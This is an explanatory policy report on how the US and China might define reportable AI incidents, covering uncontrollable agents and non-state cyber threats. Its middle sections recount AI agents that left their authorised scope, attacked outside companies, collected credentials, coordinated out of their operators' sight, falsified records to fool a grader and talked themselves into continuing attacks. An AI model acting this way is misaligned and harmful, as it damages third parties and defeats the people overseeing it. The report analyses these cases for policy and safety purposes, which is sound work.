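# When an AI security incident should be raised between governments: uncontrollable agents, non-state cyber threats and the criteria for escalation

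## What have governments agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, and what have they left undefined?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line of communication between their governments for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Each side is meant to warn the other when something goes seriously wrong with an AI system, so that the other does not have to guess at the cause after the damage reaches it. Unlike older arrangements of this kind, for nuclear accidents or outbreaks of disease, this one came without a written rule on what a state has to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote the morning after the announcement that it was not clear which incidents would be grave enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. On 17 November, two days before the presidents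 met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) listed the same gap and added that nobody had stated publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

The missing rule is hard to write for reasons beyond diplomacy. AI incidents have no obvious unit, like a dose of radiation or a confirmed case of smallpox, that officials in two countries could measure the same way. The company that runs a system also usually learns of an incident first, so the government responsible for warning others may know little when a warning would help most.

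### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running code or browsing websites, with little step-by-step human direction. Its authorised scope is the systems its operator allows it to access and the actions its operator allows it to take there. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. If the event could have caused harm but did not, it is a near miss.

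People can disagree about whether an event is an incident or a near miss. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model belonging to the American company OpenAI entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Whether this was an incident or a near miss depends on whether unauthorised entry into a government system counts as harm even if no files leak. A government required to report only incidents could decide that harm requires a leak, and not report the event.

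A threshold is a level of harm or risk above which governments treat an incident differently. A trigger is a stated condition that, once met, requires or permits a given step, such as notifying another state. For example, the hypothetical rule "notify if more than fifty hospitals lose service" is a trigger that contains a threshold, while "notify if an agent enters a foreign government's network" is a trigger without one. Whether a trigger requires or permits a step matters as much as its condition. Governments can already call each other about anything, so a trigger that permits a call only adds convenience, while one that requires a call creates a duty that a government can breach.

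"Escalation" has two senses in this field. Interstate escalation means raising an incident with another government, by notice, consultation or a call between leaders. Conflict escalation means a rise in hostility between states, from accusation to retaliation or force. The hope behind an incident channel, a standing line between governments for reporting and discussing AI incidents, is that more interstate escalation will lead to less conflict escalation. But Christopher LaRoche warns, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice or a common understanding of how to respond, one side may misread a technical event as an attack.

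### From Woodside to New York

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel and authorised further talks, according to a Los Angeles Times history of the effort written just before the May 2026 summit. Those talks opened in Geneva in May 2024 and stalled almost immediately. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US controls on exporting advanced technology to China.

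Former American officials disagree about why it stalled, and the reason affects whether a channel can work. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing regards any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. He also thinks Chinese officials found loss of control abstract, because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy while American companies raced to build a general intelligence. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was uninterested or unaware. He said Chinese technologists watch American work closely and their leading laboratories complain openly that they lack computing power. If Sullivan is right that the danger seemed abstract, experience could change Beijing's mind, and the events of 2026 provided a great deal of it. But candid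 alerts are less likely if, as Remler's account suggests, Chinese officials understood the danger in 2024 and declined to discuss it for bargaining reasons.

The two governments reached one understanding on AI before Biden left office. According to the Los Angeles Times, he and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The wording Washington published at the time was narrower, affirming human control over the decision to use such weapons. Under either version, the governments promised restraint but did not commit to telling each other anything. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they did not seem particularly interested.

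The launch of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, revived it in the spring of 2026. Many in industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel ahead of President Trump's state visit to Beijing that May. One senior official said the channel's form and how formal it should be had yet to be settled. The week after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

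On Sunday 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held twelve hours of working-level talks at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent afterwards told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes both accounts. Xi arrived in Washington three days later, and the two sides had reached an agreement by the end of his visit on 25 September.

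### One agreement, two texts

The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on Friday the 25th, Washington time. China's Foreign Ministry published its own account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two AI passages together, and they are nearly translations of each other. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", then add a single sentence on a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the Chinese expected it "in" November.

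Neither passage contains the words "notify", "serious" or "national security", although Bessent had used that last qualification, or something like it, five days earlier. Read literally, the two governments have agreed to have a channel, but not to use it or to share any particular information through it.

The visible difference between the American and Chinese texts is what they call the technology. The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and calls the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese text calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and refers to a channel for "AI incidents". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Beijing's foreign ministry, as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which does not commit China to using the term.

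The difference is probably only branding. Most press accounts treat the two terms as synonyms, and so apparently does Trump. But Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports the White House as saying that the leaders would use "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", which could mean that only some AI systems count as SI. A fault in an ordinary hospital scheduling program would then be an AI incident under the Chinese text but fall outside the American one. Researchers have also long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and some in the industry still do. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it in that sense in an essay of 22 November 2026 about the risk of humanity losing control. Under this older meaning, it is doubtful that any incident so far would count. A lawyer drafting a trigger would want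 one definition, based on capabilities or effects, and would avoid both labels.

The Chinese list ends with a separate commitment, which China's Foreign Ministry describes as the two militaries concluding a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Many conceivable AI incidents would have a military side, such as an uncontrolled agent in a naval logistics network. The published wording does not specify whether a warning about such an incident should go through the AI channel, the military channel or both.

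### Bessent's list of dangers

The closest thing to an official definition is what Bessent told CNBC on 21 September, the day after the New York talks. He said talks on protocols would come next, aimed at getting Washington and Beijing to agree on which AI dangers matter most. He suggested some possibilities: "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors."

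Neither "uncontrollable agent" nor "non-state actor" has an agreed meaning. A working definition of an uncontrollable agent is one that acts outside its authorised scope and that its operator cannot reliably stop or recall. A non-state actor is a person or group, such as a criminal gang or terrorist network, that does not act on behalf of a government. Bessent mentioned non-state actors twice, once in general and once with "cyber" in front, and it is unclear whether he meant a wider category or was speaking loosely. Qazinform, carrying a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, lists uncontrollable autonomous agents and the proliferation of cyber and biological weapons by non-state actors. A week later, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* repeated the reference to biological weapons.

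Biology would be a large addition, both because of the scale of the possible harm and because the threat can develop gradually. A hospital is hacked on a particular date, but weapons knowledge spreads to a terrorist group over months, and officials may never observe when it becomes dangerous. A channel for reporting incidents suits the hacked hospital much better. To track the spread of knowledge, governments would need something closer to routine exchange of intelligence, which these two are unlikely to offer each other.

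The two items that everyone reports do at least divide the field sensibly. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An uncontrollable agent belongs with the accidents and a gang of hackers with the attacks. Some cases are harder to classify, as Bessent's own remarks show. In the same CNBC interview he insisted that OpenAI's management, rather than "a bunch of agents", bore responsibility for the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. That assigns blame but leaves open whether the agents were uncontrollable in a sense that should have prompted a call to Beijing.

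Chinese leaders have publicly raised concerns related to both halves of the list, but they have not adopted it. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", which is relevant to the hackers. In November he also spoke of keeping AI under human control, a concern that applies to the agents.

Each government also has one half of the list, accidents or attacks, on which it would rather receive reports than send them. The best-known agent incidents of 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a channel for accidents would probably carry mostly American admissions, at least at first. On attacks, Bessent pointed to China instead. He said in November that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's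 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

### What Shenzhen added

Bessent had said in September that officials would discuss the protocols in Shenzhen in about two months, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes noted a week later that China's public summary listed no such work on testing, and that the governments had given no separate date for the exchange.

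Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue. It reports that the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had been using since May.

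The American side claimed more, with Trump announcing at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that this was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China, and that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

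The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but his wording varied. AsiaOne quotes him first on "any military decisions that SI makes", then on autonomy in "major military actions", and later on launching a "major military operation". A rule for every military decision would cover air-defence systems that fire faster than a person can react, while a rule for launching major operations would not. His account can't be checked against a text because, VOA reports, the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Like the Lima formula on nuclear weapons, it concerns restraint, and it would not establish when a duty officer in either capital should contact the other government.

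Analysts were mostly unimpressed with the summit. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thought Beijing had got the continued talks it wanted. A US rule tightening China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had already suggested, after the September summit, that that meeting's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow, though he told a panel covered by VOA that dialogue could still build some confidence. The two presidents are due to meet a fourth time in mid-December 2026, at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the business for that meeting.

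### Four descriptions of a reportable incident

Between September and November officials described the channel's purpose in at least four ways.

| Date (2026) | What the channel or mechanism is for | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | AI incidents that could affect national security | Bessent, in ABC News |
| 25 September | "SI incidents" | White House, in ChinaTechNews.com |
| 26 September | "AI incidents" | China's Foreign Ministry |
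| November | a serious incident involving the notifying government's own SI models | Bessent, in EconoTimes |

These may all be loose descriptions of one intention, but as rules they would cover different incidents. Suppose the agent that entered the Australian statistics service had instead entered a Chinese provincial one and copied nothing. That would arguably be an AI incident, but whether it was serious or could affect national security would depend on what else was on the network and which government was judging. Now suppose a criminal gang in a third country uses a freely downloadable Chinese model to shut down an American hospital. Under Bessent's November wording, China would have to give notice because the model is Chinese, even though Chinese officials might learn of the attack from American newspapers. The US government would have the information, but a rule about a state's "own"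 models would not require it to report the attack.

None of the four descriptions covers near misses. None sets a time limit either, although Bessent spoke of swift notice.

### The wider discussion

Other countries have a stake in how the two powers fill these gaps, as Australia found out. Before the September agreement, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called on Washington and Beijing to talk, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). China says it prefers the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Guo repeated this on 28 September, in the remarks that Yeni Şafak reports, but also called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway". On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further, wanting the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards",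 in the words of Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

Several forums could take part in that. The UN General Assembly created two in 2025: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet, and an independent scientific panel that assesses the evidence for them. The G7 group of rich democracies has a voluntary scheme under which AI developers report on how they manage risk. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, works on common definitions and reporting formats for AI incidents, and a network of government AI institutes compares methods of testing models. Shared definitions from that work could help governments word a trigger for notification. They would not by themselves settle when one government must alert another, because a format that lets regulators count incidents consistently can include thousands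 that no foreign ministry would want to hear about. The AI passages that Washington and Beijing published in September refer to none of these bodies. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow.

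## When does an AI agent count as uncontrollable?

A possible example of the "uncontrollable agents" that Bessent named in September 2026 had appeared that July. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, though no person had told them to attack anyone. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and sent investigators into OpenAI afterwards. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

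### What the definitions require

In its strictest use, "loss of control" means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and that people find it hard or impossible to regain control. The July attack arguably met the first condition for several days, but it did not meet the second, because OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. The company seems to reserve the term for something worse. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and describes OpenAI's models as approaching capabilities that "could allow for real loss of control".

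The European Union sets a lower threshold. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can follow to show that they comply with EU law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the code's loss-of-control category as scenarios in which humans cannot reliably direct or shut down AI systems. By that summary, the loss need not be permanent, but it is unclear whether people must lose both abilities or only one. OpenAI was not directing its agents during the July attack, but it could shut them down when it tried. The attack therefore qualifies if losing direction is enough, but probably doesn't if people must also have lost the ability to shut the system down.

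China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance from a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team. According to Zhang and colleagues, it lists loss of human control among its risks, and version 2.0, from September 2025, added preventing it as a governance principle. The framework grades risks by how a system is used, by scale and by level of intelligence. An official could apply all three criteria without asking whether anyone can switch the system off, so the grade would not show whether a particular agent was uncontrollable.

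Zhang and colleagues have in mind a much more extreme event, in which an AI evades its creators' control and acquires resources on its own to replicate itself and amass power. The July agents did acquire resources, including passwords and footholds on other companies' machines. OpenAI also found that some had stopped their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But OpenAI doesn't mention any agent copying the model itself to outside computers in its summary of the incident.

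Ortega (2025) gives the widest description in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, where loss of control means that highly capable systems end up misaligned with the intentions of the company that provides them. His sources include the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts. His description doesn't require anyone to have lost the ability to stop the system. The July case fits it easily, but so might a capable agent that cheats on a test and harms no one. Ortega considers loss of control a national security concern because of what he thinks such a system could do next, such as carry out a large cyberattack.

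So the same attack counts under Ortega's description, may count under the European one and does not count under the strict one. If the United States and China adopted different definitions, they could agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether one government should have contacted the other.

### Five conditions to check separately

It would help to ask separately whether the agent left its authorised scope, whether its operator was unaware of what it was doing, whether the operator was unable to stop it promptly, whether the agent concealed its actions, and whether it could keep running or spread elsewhere. An event can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others.

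An operator can set an agent's scope through what it intends, what it tells the agent and what its technical barriers allow. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went beyond all three, and many recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company with a leaked password was "arguably unauthorized", and carried on. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the shared message board around the start of the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical". Most of the activity came from a single model, so it is hard to certify that a model stays in scope based on a few well-behaved runs.

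The second condition depends on what counts as a company knowing something. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, but the leaders handling the case did not realise the agents were working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as several warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

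On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an attacker had broken in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. This is good evidence that the people asking did not know their company's agents were responsible. A workable test of a company's knowledge is whether someone with the authority to stop its agents understands what they are doing. By that test, OpenAI did not know until 20 July, although some of its staff had seen parts of the problem for almost two months.

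It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents promptly, because nobody there tried during the attack. There is some evidence from the week before, when the company took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access on 5 and 6 July. It restarted the tests on the 7th, and agents were back on the internet by the 8th. The company had tried to confine the agents, not shut them down, and the confinement failed within about a day. Shutting them down later worked, though it took a while. Staff began stopping the tests after an alert on 19 July, had reported by the 23rd that the main family of models was shut down, and found one more version still running on the 29th.

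The attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI stopping it. Many of the agents' runs finished at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR's investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

"Promptly" needs a specific time limit. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A company that takes a day to respond would be too late to prevent that. OpenAI has since told its responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes may be too strict for a rule between governments, but a limit of hours rather than days would fit the speed of this incident.

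METR found evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators saw were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the automated program that they believed would grade their work. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but less so about the evidence, because a human investigator may have to rely on the same record. Falsifying the record should therefore count towards judging an agent uncontrollable, whoever it was meant to fool. Deceiving the victim of an attack should be treated separately, because nearly every hacker does that and it reveals little about whether the operator has lost control.

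Whether the last condition, persistence, was met depends on whether one counts individual agents or groups of agents. As far as the published accounts show, the models kept running on computers that OpenAI controlled, and each agent's run eventually ended. But the agents left notes and tools for one another that outlasted those runs. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material from the earlier activity to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. METR's investigators also found a later wave of agents that had rediscovered the message board. An investigator who followed only one agent could have concluded that the problem had ended by itself.

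The working definition of an uncontrollable agent requires only two of these conditions, that the agent has left its scope and that it is hard to stop. The operator's ignorance and the agent's concealment matter mainly because they keep the operator from acting in time. Persistence matters more to other governments than to the operator, because it determines whether their systems are still at risk after the operator finds the problem.

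### Why intent is unnecessary

None of the five conditions depends on what the agent wanted. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked the company mainly to learn how their test would be scored. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have wanted.

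A rule that required hostile intent would have excluded the largest agent attack on record. It would also be useless in the first days of an incident, when a foreign ministry would have only the victim's logs, which show what happened to the victim's machines but not the agents' reasoning. METR and its partner Redwood Research had access to the agents' written reasoning at OpenAI, where their three people spent six days and used about $400,000 of free computing credit to analyse it.

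Intent, or something like it, still helps predict what an agent will do next. An agent seeking a test answer may stop when it gets one, while an agent trying to avoid being shut down may not. But even the first kind may continue, as the July agents did. OpenAI found that most already had the correct answer. They kept going on the mistaken assumption that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it.

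### Control comes in degrees

The same model can be easy or hard to control depending on the safeguards its operator uses. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would break into other systems during this kind of exercise. The instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left those protections out of the July tests to measure what the models could do without them. It had also not used its system for monitoring agents' reasoning. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

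These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight, and it has an obvious interest in showing that its commercial products are safe. Even if they are only roughly right, whether an agent is uncontrollable depends on the setting it runs in and who is watching it, as well as on the model. A government that receives an alert would therefore want to know both which model was involved and how the operator was running it. If other companies run the same model with fewer protections, the danger could recur elsewhere even after the first operator has fixed its problem.

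### Events that can look the same from outside

An ordinary software fault can also run for days without anyone noticing. When somebody blocks it, a faulty program usually repeats the same action until someone corrects it, whereas an agent may look for another way to reach its goal, as OpenAI's did after the repairs of early July. Until they are blocked, the two can be hard to tell apart. The outage of 4 July was a service failing under heavy use, but it was not clear at first that the users were agents.

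An agent obeying a malicious user is under that user's control, so the case belongs with Bessent's non-state actors. To distinguish it from a case of an uncontrollable agent, investigators have to find out whether a person gave the order. The existence of an order proves little, because another agent may have given it. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Hugging Face could see even less of what had happened. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that the company attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent, did not know who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement. For the next five days, the public evidence was equally consistent with an attack by a criminal gang.

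An autonomous weapon can still be under control, though the word "autonomous" causes confusion about this. An air-defence system that picks targets and fires without human approval, within limits its commanders have set, is acting inside its authorised scope. There may be good reasons to forbid such a system, but loss of control isn't one of them. If it fires outside those limits and its commanders cannot stop it, it becomes an uncontrollable agent, and governments have far less time to contact each other than with other such agents.

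A misconfigured test is the hardest of these to distinguish, as Anthropic's three cases show. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. The runs were hacking exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, when in fact they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

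What the models did next varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
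- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic considers these incidents more an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models act as their developers intend. This view is reasonable because the instructions placed no limits on where the models could look, and no model tried to escape or copy itself. If the models' scope was what the operator wrote down, it is debatable whether they exceeded it.

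The misconfiguration explains only how the models reached real systems. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model worked out that its target was real and stopped unprompted. These differences suggest a practical criterion, which is what the agent did once it had good evidence that it was outside the exercise. By that criterion, the research model's run was a misconfigured test, while the Opus runs were more than that. Anthropic notes that the research model was its newest and that the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it cautions against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

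### How the cases compare

The operator in the third set of incidents was a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. The Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its misuse filters, took two. The Institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

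According to the Institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity took place from 25 to 28 July, the attempts failed and the Institute knew of no real-world harm. This makes the incident a near miss. If the activity continued until the Institute contained it, most of those days passed before anyone noticed. The activity was also more severe than the Institute had expected, and it showed "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" (quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*).

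About one run in twelve went wrong in a single exercise in London, compared with six in 141,006 in a review of many exercises at Anthropic. The two figures are not comparable because of this difference in scope, but they are a reason not to quote any single rate of misbehaviour for "AI agents".

| Condition | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | UK AI Security Institute |
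|---|---|---|---|
| Left authorised scope | Yes, and many agents recognised it | Yes by intent, though the instructions set no limit on targets | Yes, in 10 of 122 runs |
| Operator did not know | Yes until 20 July, despite earlier signs | Yes, from April until the review of late July | Yes, until discovery |
| Operator could not stop it promptly | Attempt to confine them failed in early July; shutdown worked after 19 July | Untested, because nobody knew | No, contained within about an hour of discovery |
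| Concealed its actions | Yes from the automated scorer, rarely from people | No concealment from the operator reported | Possible signs |
| Could keep running or spread | Access and shared notes outlasted individual agents | Malicious package spread to 15 systems; no model copied itself | Attempts on outside targets failed |

The Hugging Face attack comes closest to the working definition. The Anthropic cases fit it less well because they were due mainly to the operator's ignorance, and the British case does not meet the third condition.

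The British case also shows a problem with a rule that each government should give notice of serious incidents involving its own models. Both models were American, but the British government was running them. Read literally, the rule would require the US government to give notice, even though the people who knew what had happened were in London.

### Uncontrollable agents or negligent operators?

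Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and added that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". If he is right, calling the agent "uncontrollable" understates the responsibility of a company that wasn't paying attention.

There is plenty of evidence for the charge of carelessness. OpenAI's staff had warnings from late May, advised against stopping the test in June and restarted testing two days after discovering a serious compromise. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Its models' intrusions went unnoticed from April, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed them either. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that does not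 rule out carelessness.

The opposing argument is that OpenAI could not have expected its agents' actions even with reasonable attention. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company had tested, divided the work among hundreds of agents and recovered from the company's repairs within a day. OpenAI described these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". But its own account weakens this argument, because the company believes monitoring it already had would have caught the attack early.

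The two descriptions are compatible. A driver who never has the brakes checked is to blame for a crash even though the car couldn't stop. Bessent's remark about slowing down concerns what a company can choose to do over months, so it doesn't help when agents are attacking someone and nobody at the company knows. Negligence affects who pays and who is punished. It may also affect whether a state must answer for the damage, which is a separate legal question. A warning to another government should depend on whether the operator controlled the agents at the time. An exception for carelessness would have kept most of the 2026 incidents out of the channel and given officials a reason to spend the first days arguing about fault.

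The evidence is weakest on what OpenAI knew and how soon it could have stopped its agents, because it comes almost entirely from what OpenAI has published. METR's investigators read the transcripts, so they could check for themselves that agents acted outside their scope and tampered with records. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it investigated the attack, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

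## When does a cyberattack by a non-state group using AI become a national-security concern?

The other half of Bessent's list concerns people who deliberately use AI to attack. A non-state AI-enabled cyber threat is a cyberattack, or serious preparation for one, by a non-state actor that AI makes substantially more capable. Whether such an attack concerns a national security council as well as the police depends mostly on what it hit.

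Officials worried about such attacks well before the September agreement. In May 2026, the American and Chinese delegations in Beijing planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Government officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. By early September, curbing AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American agenda for Xi's visit, according to the Nikkei report summarised in The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

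In November Bessent gave the example of an attack the month before, in which hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops and turned up the temperature at night, spoiling the food. He said they had used a Chinese AI model, but there is little public evidence that they used AI. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that the French government blames a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which would make it a state attack.

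### Who carried out the attack

Several kinds of attacker fall between a government's own hackers and a criminal gang with no government ties. Under the working definition, an attacker counts as non-state if it did not act for a government in the attack at hand.

- A proxy group attacks targets that a government wants hit, usually for money, weapons or protection. If the government gave the order, the attack falls outside the non-state category.
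- A contractor hacks for a government under contract. The same people may rob companies on their own account in the evenings, and those robberies are non-state attacks.
- Tolerated criminals choose their own targets and keep the money, and their government leaves them alone as long as the victims are foreign. They are non-state actors, although their government could probably stop them if it wanted to.
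- A lone individual is the clearest non-state actor and used to be the least worrying, since one person could do only so much.

It is often unclear whether the group behind an attack is working for a state. After the American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, researchers at the security firm Trustwave identified more than 60 hacking groups that support Iran. Some had ties to military or intelligence agencies and others were independent, according to ABC News' *Iranian-backed hackers go to work after US strikes*. One group, Handala, presents itself as a pro-Palestinian collective, but American authorities link it to Iran's intelligence ministry. Gulf News' *From FBI chief to US jails* describes how Handala stole inmate data from American jails in late 2026 and sent bomb threats to prisoners' tablets. If the authorities are right, a rule about non-state actors would not cover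 those threats, even though it would cover the same threats from an independent group.

Finding out whether a state is behind an attack takes time. France named the Iranian unit four weeks after the refrigerator attacks, and KJZZ reports that the US government has still not officially attributed the August attacks on American water plants, which most experts link to Iran. If a government had to establish the attacker's status before warning anyone, the warning would usually come after the damage was done.

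### What AI contributed

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. If a gang could break into two hospitals a month by hand and twenty with AI agents, the uplift is eighteen hospitals a month. If the gang uses a chatbot only to correct the grammar of its ransom notes, the uplift is close to zero, even though investigators will find that the gang used AI.

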